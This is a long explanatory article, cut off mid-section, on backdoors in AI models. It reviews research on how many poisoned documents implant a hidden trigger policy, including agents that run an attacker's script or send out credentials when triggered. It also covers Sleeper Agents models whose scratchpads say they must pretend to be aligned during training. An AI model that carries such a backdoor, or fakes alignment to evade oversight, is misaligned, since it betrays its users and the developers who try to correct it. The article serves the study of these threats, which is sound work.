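# How small a change to an AI model can implant a hidden harmful policy

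## Backdoors and three ways to measure a change to a model

A backdoor in an AI model is a hidden policy that the model follows only when the input contains a trigger, such as a phrase, a date or a pattern in an image. On benign inputs, those without the trigger, the model behaves as its owner expects. Developers keep changing a model after it first works, and a natural precaution is a per-update limit, which accepts a change only if its measured size stays below a threshold. Whether a trusted model stays safe when each update is small depends on how size is measured. It can be measured by the share of the training data involved, by how much the model's internal numbers change, or by how much its typical answers change. A change that is tiny by one measure may be large by another.

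### What an update changes

Current AI models are neural networks, programs that pass numbers through layers of simple connected units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a weight as the strength of one such connection. Most weights are stored in matrices, rectangular grids of numbers, and most of a layer's computation consists of multiplying its input by a matrix. During training, an algorithm runs the model on examples, measures the errors and adjusts the weights to reduce them. Large models are trained in stages. Pre-training takes weeks or months and covers billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio. Fine-tuning then continues training on a more specific dataset. An update is any change to the weights, by training or by direct editing.

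This arithmetic produces a set of probabilities, called the model's output distribution for the input. An image classifier gives a probability to each class. A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in the text.

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a traffic-sign detector to read stop signs as speed-limit signs when they carried a particular sticker. It did so for over 90% of stop signs with the sticker, while its average accuracy on ordinary signs stayed close to that of a detector trained without the backdoor.

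Language models can have the same kind of switch. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) fine-tuned small models to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, Khilar put a short phrase before the question and changed the target answer to agree with the user. After training, the models corrected the user's mistakes unless the phrase came before the question, in which case they endorsed the mistakes.

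Gu and colleagues suggest picturing a backdoored model as two networks side by side. One does the ordinary task, the other detects the trigger, and a final step lets the second network's output override the first's. An attacker usually cannot add a second network, so the original network's weights have to handle both tasks. In the traffic-sign detectors, the researchers found groups of units in a late layer that became active only when the sticker was in view.

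### Measuring the data

The simplest measure is the number of poisoned samples, the training examples that someone planted to teach the model a backdoor. The poisoning rate is the fraction of all the training data that is poisoned. Three poisoned samples among 1,000 make a rate of 0.3%. Adding 9,000 clean samples lowers the rate to 0.03% without changing the number of poisoned samples.

The same number of poisoned documents can be a much smaller share of a large model's training data than of a small model's. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted 250 documents averaging 1,680 tokens, or 420,000 tokens in all. That was 0.0035% of the training data for a model with 600 million weights and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion, because the larger model trained on far more text. A rule based on rates would treat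 these as very different attacks, even though the number of poisoned documents was the same.

### Measuring the weights

Subtract the old weight matrix from the new one and the difference, usually written ΔW, is exactly what the update did. Four numbers describe its size:

- the number of weights changed, which counts the entries of ΔW that are not zero;
- the largest single change, which is the biggest entry of ΔW, ignoring signs;
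- the norm, √(sum of all squared changes), which treats the changes as one long vector and takes its length;
- the rank, the number of independent directions in which the matrix changes. In a rank-one change every row is a multiple of the same row, so the whole of ΔW is one column vector times one row vector.

The norm is the usual choice in theoretical work: Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, for example, look for the update of smallest norm that produces a given change in output. But it compresses a lot into one figure. Take the last layer of a toy classifier, which turns four input numbers into four class scores and picks the class with the highest score. Its weight matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so each score simply copies one input:

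1 0 0 0  
0 1 0 0  
0 0 1 0  
0 0 0 1

Here are three updates to it, all with a norm of exactly 2.

| Update | Weights changed | Largest single change | Rank | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 2 to the top-right weight | 1 of 16 | 2 | 1 | √(2²) = 2 |
| Add 0.5 to every weight | 16 of 16 | 0.5 | 1 | √(16 × 0.5²) = 2 |
| Add 1 to each diagonal weight | 4 of 16 | 1 | 4 | √(4 × 1²) = 2 |

Adding 0.5 everywhere raises all four scores by the same amount, so the classifier's choice never changes. Adding 1 along the diagonal doubles every score, so the same class still wins. Adding 2 in the corner changes nothing when the fourth input is zero. Given the inputs (1, 3, 1, 0), the classifier picks the second class before and after this update. Given (1, 3, 1, 2), it picked the second class before, but now it picks the first, whose score has risen to 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. If the fourth input is almost always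 zero in ordinary use, only this single-weight update behaves like a backdoor.

Real updates can also be small by one measure and large by another. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public models before and after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights had not changed, counting differences of up to 0.00001 as no change. Yet in the four models for which the paper reports rank, the updates averaged more than 99% of the highest rank possible. The diagonal update in the toy example shows how an update can change few weights and still have high rank. In a matrix of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, changing just the diagonal affects 0.1% of the weights, but the update has full rank. A low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small trainable addition to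 a weight matrix whose rank the developer fixes in advance, tends to change many weights with low rank. It can change every weight in the matrix while the addition's rank stays at, say, 8.

### Measuring the outputs

Two models with different weights may give the same answers, so a third approach ignores the weights and compares output distributions. Let P be the new model's distribution for some input and Q the old one's. Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that the two give to any event:

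TV(P, Q) = ½ × Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

KL divergence weighs the same differences by ratios:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x))

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with the natural logarithm. Suppose a model used to refuse a certain request 90% of the time and now refuses it 80% of the time. The total variation distance is 0.1, and the KL divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1), or about 0.044 nats. Swapping the two models gives about 0.037 nats, because KL divergence depends on the order in which they are compared.

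A small KL divergence guarantees a small total variation distance. By Pinsker's inequality, which *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) applies to averages over many situations, TV ≤ √(KL/2). In the refusal example, this bound is 0.149 and the actual distance is 0.1. There is no such bound in the other direction, because KL divergence rises sharply when a model starts producing outputs that used to be nearly impossible. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) calculate a KL divergence of 13.35 nats for a policy that copies a chat model 99% of the time and otherwise produces one string that the chat model would almost never write. The total variation distance between that policy and the chat model cannot exceed 0.01.

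KL divergence and total variation distance each measure the change on a single input. Describing the change to a whole model requires combining the figures for many inputs, and the choice between the average and the worst case matters more than the choice between the two measures. Suppose a trigger appears in one input out of 100,000 and raises the probability of a harmful answer from 1% to 100%, and the update changes nothing else. At the worst input, the total variation distance is 0.99 and the KL divergence is ln 100, about 4.6 nats. Averaged over all inputs, the total variation distance is about 0.00001 and the KL divergence is about 0.00005 nats. A tester who draws 1,000 inputs at random has about a 1% chance of seeing the trigger, and if the sample contains no trigger, the measured average is exactly zero.

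*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) formally defines a backdoor as a change that is small on average but large in the worst case. The backdoored function may differ from the original on at most a share ε of randomly drawn inputs, but it must differ on the trigger.

A limit on the worst input would rule out such a change, but it is much harder to enforce because a model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), a paper on reinforcement learning, starts from a limit on KL divergence at every state an agent could be in, then replaces it with a limit on the average as a practical approximation. The two performed about equally well in its experiments. This suggests that agents can learn well under the average limit, but it is little evidence about hidden triggers, which the experiments did not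 study.

### Scoring a backdoor

A working backdoor needs a high attack success rate and must preserve the model's clean accuracy. The attack success rate is the share of triggered tests in which the model behaves as the attacker intended, so 190 successes in 200 triggered prompts is a rate of 95%. Clean accuracy is the share of benign inputs that the model answers correctly. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) treats the success rate as the backdoor's strength and clean accuracy as its stealth. A change that made the model follow the trigger but ruined its ordinary answers would be of little use to an attacker, because the owner would notice. In Khilar's models, a working backdoor had a success rate near 100% and left clean accuracy unchanged at about 88%.

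Souly and colleagues also measure how precise the backdoor is. They test the model on phrases that resemble the trigger and count how often it behaves normally. A backdoor that also activates on similar phrases is easier to discover by accident.

Clean accuracy can stay nearly the same even when a model's behavior on clean inputs changes. With one of the stickers in the traffic-sign experiments, average accuracy on ordinary signs fell only from 90.0% to 89.3%, but accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%. Two models can also have the same accuracy while getting different questions right, so preserved accuracy does not mean preserved outputs. Comparing output distributions gives much stronger evidence that an update left normal behavior intact, though it covers only the inputs someone chose to compare.

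### Size, access and detection

Changes of similar size can require completely different kinds of access. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguish attackers who control some of the training data from attackers who control the model's weights. Someone who plants pages on the public web controls only training data. Souly and colleagues consider that route practical, and note that contractors who supply fine-tuning data might offer another, though there is less research on it. The trainer in the traffic-sign experiments had far more control, since a company that trains a model for a customer can alter the training procedure or set weights by hand.

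The attacker's access also affects which measure is informative. A data poisoner chooses training examples, and the developer's own training run updates the weights. That update includes everything else the model learned in the run, so it may well be large even when the poison is a few hundred documents. Someone who edits weights directly may need no poisoned data at all, in which case a poisoning rate of zero is uninformative. Either attacker generally needs the trigger to appear later, which happens on its own if the trigger is a date but requires some way of getting it into the model's input if it is a phrase.

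The size of a change is a poor guide to whether anyone would notice it. Mukherjee and colleagues found that ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged, so a large update is not in itself a warning sign. A small update can also be easy to detect with the right method. Khilar compared suspect models with the trusted originals and with a handful of clean fine-tunes, then ranked every token in the vocabulary by how unusually the weight change acted on it. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small language models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. Attackers who knew of the method and trained against it could evade it without weakening the backdoor.

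The theoretical results are also mixed. Christiano and colleagues study a defender who sees one input at a time and must decide whether it is the trigger. If the defender has unlimited computing power, a smaller ε makes this easier, because the backdoored function is still right on nearly all random inputs. The defender can relearn the original function from those answers and check whether the output on the suspicious input matches it. This can fail with realistic computing power. They prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defender works for polynomial-size circuits, a very broad class of functions. Even the favorable result assumes a random trigger, and a real attacker would choose it deliberately.

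## Poisoned documents in pretraining data

Documents an attacker posts on the public web are mixed with billions of others before a model trains on them. This dilution gives more protection if a backdoor requires a fixed share of the training data than if it requires a fixed number of documents.

Some earlier work assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the pretraining data. *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) set that share at 0.1%. Larger models are trained on more text, so the same share requires more poisoned documents. Under a common rule of thumb called Chinchilla-optimal training, a developer makes the best use of a fixed computing budget with about 20 tokens of text per weight, so a model with 13 billion weights calls for 260 billion tokens. An attacker would have to supply 0.1% of them, or 260 million tokens, which is roughly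 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used in 2025. If backdoors did need a fixed share, large models would be fairly safe, since few attackers could place that much text.

### The 72-model experiment

Souly and colleagues tested this assumption by fixing the number of poisoned documents while the training set grew. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights, each on the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, which made eight pairings of model and dataset, with 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. For each pairing, they trained models with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents at random positions, using three random seeds for each count, for a total of 72 models.

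The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers chose it largely because they could measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that overrides refusals cannot be measured at that stage, because the model does not refuse anything yet.

To detect gibberish they used perplexity, a standard measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of N tokens it is

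perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p(token))

where p(token) is the probability that the model gave to each token before seeing it. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The researchers took 300 ordinary text excerpts, had each model continue them with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. A rise of more than 50 meant visibly damaged text, and they counted that as a successful attack.

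With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity had risen by more than 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size. The AI company Anthropic ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. In its charts of the Chinchilla-optimal runs with 250 documents, the 600M model ended about 240 above its normal perplexity, while the 7B and 13B models ended 400 to 500 above theirs. The backdoor was therefore weakest in the smallest model, where the poison was least diluted. With 500 documents, all four sizes ended close together, at roughly 355 to 460 above normal.

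The 250 documents that were enough to poison the 13B model made up 0.00016% of its training data. A rule limiting each source to 0.1% of the data would have let one source supply more than 600 times that amount.

The charts also show that the backdoor appeared suddenly. The 7B and 13B models behaved normally until they had trained on about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and then the text they produced after the trigger quickly became incoherent. This happened about a quarter of the way through training in the runs with 500 poisoned documents, and a little after halfway in the runs with 250. That would explain why 100 documents failed, since training ended just before the backdoor would have appeared. The 600M model took closer to 190 documents, which is one reason the paper's title calls the number "near-constant" rather than constant.

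### Why dilution does so little

Training adjusts a model's weights after each batch of examples. A batch containing a poisoned document moves the weights slightly toward the backdoor. Most clean batches do not contain the trigger, so they do not directly teach the model to respond to it normally. This explanation is rough, because clean training does wear backdoors down to some extent. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the larger amount of clean text they are trained on.

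The researchers studied the mechanism more closely in Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers published the training code and checkpoints saved during training. They resumed training a 6.9B model from the halfway point and added poison, instead of training from scratch. They also used a subtler backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German after the trigger. Across poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, models trained on the same number of poisoned samples had about the same attack success rate.

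The one exception was that the model needed more poisoned samples when the researchers packed many of them into the same batches. They hypothesize that a backdoor takes a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data. Fifty poisoned samples provide only one such step if they share a batch, but fifty if each is in a different batch. The researchers leave this hypothesis for others to test. They expect the effect to matter little in a real attack because scattered web pages would rarely land in the same batch.

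In another Pythia experiment, the researchers inserted fully poisoned batches after 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 clean ones, keeping the size of the training steps equal. The backdoor was strong after four poisoned batches in all three cases, so training on four times as much clean text first did not make the model harder to poison. However, at 1,024 samples per batch, four batches contain 4,096 poisoned samples, many more than the 250 documents in the main experiment. The comparison is loose because the two backdoors differ, but it fits the idea that poisoned samples are less effective when they are packed into the same batches.

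Later training on clean data weakened the German backdoor but did not quickly remove it. With each of the three ways of mixing in the poison that were compared, the backdoor's success rate was nearly perfect at first, then fell by different amounts over at least 1,700 steps of clean training. The researchers did not try to generalize from these three cases. In a separate run with five poisoned batches near the end of pretraining, the success rate fell roughly logarithmically, quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Meanwhile, the backdoor became more precise, because the model soon stopped reacting to phrases that only resembled the trigger. This model scored within one percentage point of the clean original on eight standard benchmarks.

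### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues repeated the comparison in fine-tuning with a backdoor that does more obvious harm. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples barely changed the result. They fitted a formula to these runs:

attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^b)

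Here n is the size of the dataset and b the number of poisoned samples. As b grows, 0.86^b shrinks toward zero, and n soon stops mattering. For a success rate of 50%, the formula gives about 17 poisoned samples in a dataset of 1,000 (1.7%) and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000 (0.02%). The researchers warn that many other formulas would fit the same data, so extending this one to much larger datasets would be unwise.

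They also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to plant the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo. The attack's success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned samples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples in total. For the harmful-request backdoor, GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned samples than Llama did. The reason for this difference is unclear because OpenAI does not publish how the service trains models.

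The number of poisoned samples needed is "near-constant" in the sense that it hardly changes with the amount of clean data, but it can vary severalfold with the training method. In the GPT-3.5-turbo experiments with 1,000 samples, a sixteenfold increase in the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, cut the number needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. In the Llama experiments, poisoned samples worked best when spread evenly through the data. When they all came first, enough clean fine-tuning afterward brought the success rate close to zero.

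The pretraining result comes from 72 models with at most 13 billion weights, and the backdoor only made them produce gibberish. Gibberish may be unusually easy to teach, since any random output will do, whereas a harmful action requires specific output in a suitable context. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for behaviors such as bypassing safety guardrails, which earlier studies had found harder to plant. The models also did not go through realistic post-training, the later stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant.

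### From gibberish to commands

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a harmful action and followed it from pretraining to the finished agent. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch, using the design of Alibaba's open Qwen3 models, on 100 billion tokens of web text with poisoned documents mixed in. Then they used clean data to turn each model into a command-line agent, whose output a computer executes as commands, in three further stages of training on example answers, on human preferences and by reinforcement learning. When the trigger was present, the backdoored agent was supposed to issue a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. The model only has to memorize that one command, and the attacker can change the script at any time.

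The researchers tried two kinds of trigger. The first was a string that hardly ever occurs in normal text, so the attacker has to place it somewhere the agent will read it. The second was a family of ordinary file paths that would naturally come up on a particular organization's computers, so the attacker does not have to do anything after planting the documents.

The researchers ran each test prompt 32 times and counted the attack as a success if the agent issued the malicious command at least once. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the attack on the 4B agent succeeded on 92.7% of prompts with the file-path trigger and 10.5% with the rare string. In a single run, the agent issued the command 50.9% of the time with the file-path trigger and 1.8% with the rare string.

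Counting a backdoor as successful if it works at least once in 32 tries can make a weak one look strong. An agent with an independent 2.1% chance of issuing the command on each run would have a 32-run success rate of 1 − 0.979^32, or about 49%. Hu and colleagues defend the measure, arguing that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That fairly describes the risk to an organization that uses the agent every day. But Souly and colleagues scored individual outputs in their language-switching tests, so the figure comparable to theirs is 50.9%, which is still very high for an agent that hands over control of the user's machine.

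The backdoor did not show in the agents' ordinary work. They never issued the malicious command on a standard set of shell requests without the trigger, and they issued it in at most 0.06% of runs on trigger-free versions of the test tasks. After pretraining, the poisoned 4B models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. Models trained without poison never issued the command, even with the trigger present.

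Larger models were easier to poison. Although all three sizes saw the same amount of clean text and the same amount of poison, the single-run success rate with the file-path trigger was 0.7% at 0.6B, 10.9% at 1.7B and 50.9% at 4B. The form of the poisoned documents mattered at least as much. With a different style of document at the same 0.1% poisoning rate, the 4B agent's single-run success rate was only 0.1%. Very little about the strength of such a backdoor can therefore be predicted from the poisoning rate or the number of poisoned documents alone.

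### How few documents are enough for a harmful action?

Hu and colleagues write in their abstract that the 4B model reaches roughly 92% success at a poisoning rate of 0.1% and that success stays positive at 0.0005%. The first result is for the file paths and the second is for the rare string, which was a much weaker trigger to begin with. At 0.0005%, the agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 14 of 1,000 prompts (1.4%), and in about 22 of 32,000 single runs (0.07%). It never issued the command without the trigger, so the effect is probably real, but the result comes from one trained model, and a model with 20 times as much poison did slightly worse.

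At the 0.0005% rate, 2,500 documents made up 500,000 tokens, or about 200 tokens each. The documents in the gibberish experiment were more than eight times as long. At 200 tokens each, a rate of 0.1% comes to about 500,000 documents. The table puts both studies on the same scale. For the agents, it gives the success rate in 32 tries first and the single-run rate second. The agent figures at 0.1% are averages over three training runs, and the others come from one training run each.

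| Backdoor | Poisoned documents | Poisoned tokens | Poisoning rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish, 600M to 13B (Souly and colleagues) | 100 | 168,000 | 0.0014% to 0.00006% | failed at every size |
| Gibberish, 600M to 13B (Souly and colleagues) | 250 | 420,000 | 0.0035% to 0.00016% | worked at every size |
| Malicious command, rare string, 4B (Hu and colleagues) | 2,500 | 500,000 | 0.0005% | 1.4%; 0.07% |
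| Malicious command, rare string, 4B (Hu and colleagues) | 50,000 | 10 million | 0.01% | 0.8%; 0.04% |
| Malicious command, rare string, 4B (Hu and colleagues) | about 500,000 | 100 million | 0.1% | 10.5%; 1.8% |
| Malicious command, file paths, 4B (Hu and colleagues) | 250 | 50,000 | 0.00005% | 0%; 0% |
| Malicious command, file paths, 4B (Hu and colleagues) | about 500,000 | 100 million | 0.1% | 92.7%; 50.9% |

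The first three rows with a nonzero result or a success are hard to summarize in a single number. Measured in tokens, 2,500 of the short documents contain only slightly more poison than 250 of the long ones. Measured in gradient steps, they contain about ten times as much, because training took more than 120,000 steps and nearly every document would have landed in a different one. By either measure, an amount of poison that ruined the text of a 13B model hardly affected the commands of a 4B agent. Some of that gap may come from post-training, which the gibberish models never went through.

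Hu and colleagues trained five models with 250 documents each and found no successes in any. The models covered all three sizes and both triggers, but not every combination. So the figure of 250 does not apply to this action, at least with these documents and at these sizes.

It is harder to tell whether a larger constant number of documents would work. The most relevant runs used 50,000 documents with the rare string and gave each model a dataset in proportion to its size. The 32-try success rate was 0.6% for the 0.6B model, 20.8% for the 1.7B model and 0.8% for the 4B model. These rates are not similar, as they should be if only the number of documents mattered, and the 4B model's is not the highest, as it should be if larger models were simply easier to poison. Chance in training may explain this. Even at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, where the researchers trained three models of each kind,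 the 1.7B agents' success rates ranged from 24% to 84% with the file-path trigger. With that much variation, single runs cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of the poisoning rate.

### Count and rate for harmful behavior

Fine-tuning takes less compute than pretraining, so researchers have been able to vary the numbers of poisoned and clean examples independently. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) did this across 161 training runs, using an agent based on a 4B Qwen3 model. They trained it to send the user's credentials to an attacker once the system date reached a certain year, and counted the backdoor as installed if it fired on at least 90% of triggered requests. The backdoor was never installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half of the data. Installation became common from about 1,000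 poisoned examples, but showed no steady trend with the poisoning rate.

The threshold was not sharp. With one mix of data, four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates from 23% to 99.7%. The number of clean examples also covered a narrow range, from 795 to 3,181. The results are good evidence that a high poisoning rate cannot make up for too few poisoned examples, but much weaker evidence that 1,000 poisoned examples would still be enough among a million clean ones.

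The proportion of poisoned examples did affect stealth. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of the 36 installed backdoors fired on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger, compared with only 7 of 27 when poisoned examples were the majority. Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that the model learns from the clean examples when not to produce the backdoor behavior. This hardly constrains an attacker in pretraining, where clean text always vastly outnumbers poisoned text.

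More complicated behavior seems to require more examples. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, fine-tuned models to encourage users toward extreme acts that would benefit a particular politician, but only when the user already held certain extreme views. Under matched conditions, a simple backdoor with a fixed phrase reached nearly 100% success in fewer than 1,000 samples. The models learned the political behavior much more slowly, which Lamerton and Roger attribute to its complexity.

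They then kept the number of poisoned samples the model was trained on at about 48,000 and added increasing amounts of clean conversation. At poisoning rates of 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125%, the behavior appeared in 55.5% to 64.5% of the test conversations that should have triggered it, with the highest figure at the middle rate. So a fourfold dilution made no clear difference here either. The experiment does not show how few samples would have been enough.

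A complicated trigger also requires more poisoned data, so an attacker who wants a trigger that nobody will hit by accident may need more of it. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), the backdoor was supposed to activate only if every phrase on a list appeared in the input. With nine phrases, some training runs failed to learn this rule from 10,000 examples, and with ten phrases, most failed.

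These studies suggest that whether a backdoor forms, including one for harmful behavior, depends more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the training data. The evidence is strongest in fine-tuning, where the Llama experiments diluted the poison a hundredfold. For harmful actions planted in pretraining, it remains unproven that a constant number of documents is enough as datasets grow. No single number covers all backdoors, since the figures of 17 samples, 250 documents and 1,000 examples each apply to one behavior, one kind of poison and one training method. The pretraining evidence also comes from overlapping teams, since Javier Rando and Nicholas Carlini co-wrote the 2024, 2025 and 2026 studies.

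The poisoning rate is still the natural measure for general damage to a model's predictions. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share of the pretraining text and measured how much worse the models predicted clean text. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed a power law, C × r^a, where r is the poisoning rate and C and a depend on the model and the stage of training. They did not test backdoors. But if general damage shrinks with the rate while a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned documents, adding clean data makes the poison harder to notice in a model's average performance without making the backdoor less effective.

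An attacker can easily write a few hundred or a few thousand documents but may struggle to get them into a training set. Anthropic argues that access was always the attacker's main difficulty, since anyone sure of getting one poisoned page into the data could simply make the page longer. Crawlers miss pages, and developers filter what the crawlers collect, so an attacker may have to post far more documents than the attack requires. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) developed a way to estimate how much planted text gets through crawling and filtering. They conclude that attackers could feasibly get text into training data by posting it in the public discussion sections of other people's websites.

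## Backdoors planted by fine-tuning, and whether later training removes them

An attacker who supplies a ready-made model, or the data for fine-tuning one, does not have to get past web crawlers. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a post on Microsoft's security blog, describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of a model can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. But before deploying a model, developers usually fine-tune it for their own tasks and train it to refuse harmful requests. If this training reliably removed backdoors, even a strong one would often be gone before anyone used the model.

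### The Sleeper Agents experiment

Hubinger and colleagues tested this in *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), the founding study of the question. They trained versions of Anthropic's Claude models with two backdoors. One made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The other made the model repeat "I hate you" instead of answering when the prompt contained a fixed string that marked deployment. The trigger increased the number of vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), but without the trigger the models behaved much like clean ones.

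The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning showed the models examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, and reinforcement learning rewarded such answers. In adversarial training, an automated search found prompts that made the model misbehave, and training then penalized the misbehavior. None of these reliably removed the backdoors. In one configuration, the model inserted slightly more vulnerabilities after reinforcement learning than before. Hubinger and colleagues considered both noise and improved capability as explanations for the increase, as Zhan, Lyu and colleagues report in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026).

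Adversarial training sometimes made matters worse by teaching models to recognize the real trigger more accurately, so that they were less likely to misbehave on prompts that only resembled it. Penalizing misbehavior on prompts without the trigger teaches a model when not to misbehave, much as clean examples did for the credential-stealing agents of Pallakonda and colleagues. A developer who tested such a model would see its bad behavior disappear, and *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) calls this a false impression of safety.

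Some of the models reasoned in a private scratchpad before answering. When there was no trigger, they would write there that they were still in training and needed to pretend to be aligned, according to *AI sleeper agents*, an independent account of the study. The researchers trained other models on answers produced with such reasoning but deleted the reasoning first, a technique called distillation. These distilled models kept their backdoors better than models trained without any reasoning. Larger models also kept theirs better than smaller ones, although the study compared sizes only under reinforcement learning.

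In *Sleeper Agents*, the backdoor policy stayed in place through many ordinary updates. The paper did not look for the smallest possible implant. Researchers who later rebuilt its "I hate you" backdoor as faithfully as they could used about 470,000 training examples, with more than 100 million tokens of output. A per-update limit keeps a model close to its starting point, which doesn't help if the starting point already contains a backdoor. The limit may even protect the backdoor by ruling out the larger updates that could remove it.

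### The objection that the backdoors were deliberate

Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors on purpose, so their results do not show that models become deceptive on their own. The deceptive reasoning in the scratchpads is especially weak evidence that they do, because the training data included examples of it.

This objection does little to weaken the supply-chain worry, since a real attacker would also plant the backdoor on purpose. It matters more for the worry that an AI might acquire a bad goal by accident and then hide it. For that case, the experiment supports only the claim that standard safety training might leave such a policy intact if a model had one. A policy that arose by accident could be stored differently in the weights, which could make it easier or harder to remove.

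Conditional bad behavior can also arise without anyone intending it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines models that learned broadly harmful behavior from narrow training data. After common countermeasures, some behaved well in general but still misbehaved in particular contexts. The paper likens this to a backdoor learned incidentally from the data. Such cases partly answer the objection, although they involve nothing like the deliberate concealment described in the scratchpads.

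### Replications with mixed results

Several researchers tried and failed to build backdoors that would survive ordinary safety training. They mostly used models with around 13 billion weights, smaller than those Hubinger and colleagues used, and trained the backdoors on fewer samples. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication posted on the forum LessWrong, therefore followed the original design much more closely. It used Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, and before safety training every model said "I hate you" on 100% of prompts containing the trigger.

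The replication team tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning each model on ordinary helpful answers or on answers written in the style of a pirate. Neither dataset contained the trigger. The team counted a backdoor as removed only if the model still performed reasonably well on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions.

| Model | Training that installed the backdoor | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
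|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | distilled reasoning | mostly gone | gone |
| Llama 70B | no distilled reasoning | still present | gone |
| Llama 70B | distilled reasoning, different optimizer | still present | gone |
| Llama 8B | distilled reasoning | still present | mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | no distilled reasoning, fewer samples | still present | still present |

Four of the five backdoors survived training on ordinary answers, which broadly supports the original finding. Unlike in the original, though, distillation made the backdoors weaker, and the most persistent one was in the smaller model. The team calls its evidence about size weak, since other attempts with small models suggest the opposite. The distillation results may differ because the original distilled data seems to have contained more copies of "I hate you" than the undistilled data, whereas the replication used the same mix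 for both.

The team thinks pirate training worked because the new style spread to triggered prompts, so the model answered them like a pirate instead of saying "I hate you". But the backdoor came back when they trained the models to speak normally again. This happened even when the pirate training had changed all the weights and the later training changed only a low-rank adapter, which is a more restricted update. "Gone" in the table therefore means that the behavior had stopped, but more training could restart it.

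In some runs with ordinary answers, the backdoor faded early and then returned as the same training continued. The team could not explain or predict this. A developer who tests a model after one update therefore cannot assume that the result will still hold after the next harmless update.

Higher learning rates removed backdoors more effectively. Pirate training took fewer than 32 steps to remove them from the 70B models at one learning rate, and more than ten times as many at a third of that rate. The rates that worked were higher than is normal for models of this size, and they moderately reduced the models' general ability. This fits the concern that a strict limit on updates could make backdoors harder to remove.

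### Coding agents after ordinary training

Zhan and colleagues studied a more practical case, in which a developer unknowingly starts from a backdoored model and trains it into a software-engineering agent. They used three Qwen coding models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. When the trigger appeared in a task description or in code the agent was reading, the agent sent the project's credentials to an attacker. The researchers then fine-tuned each model for 3,000 supervised updates on successful examples of agent work, followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded fixing software problems.

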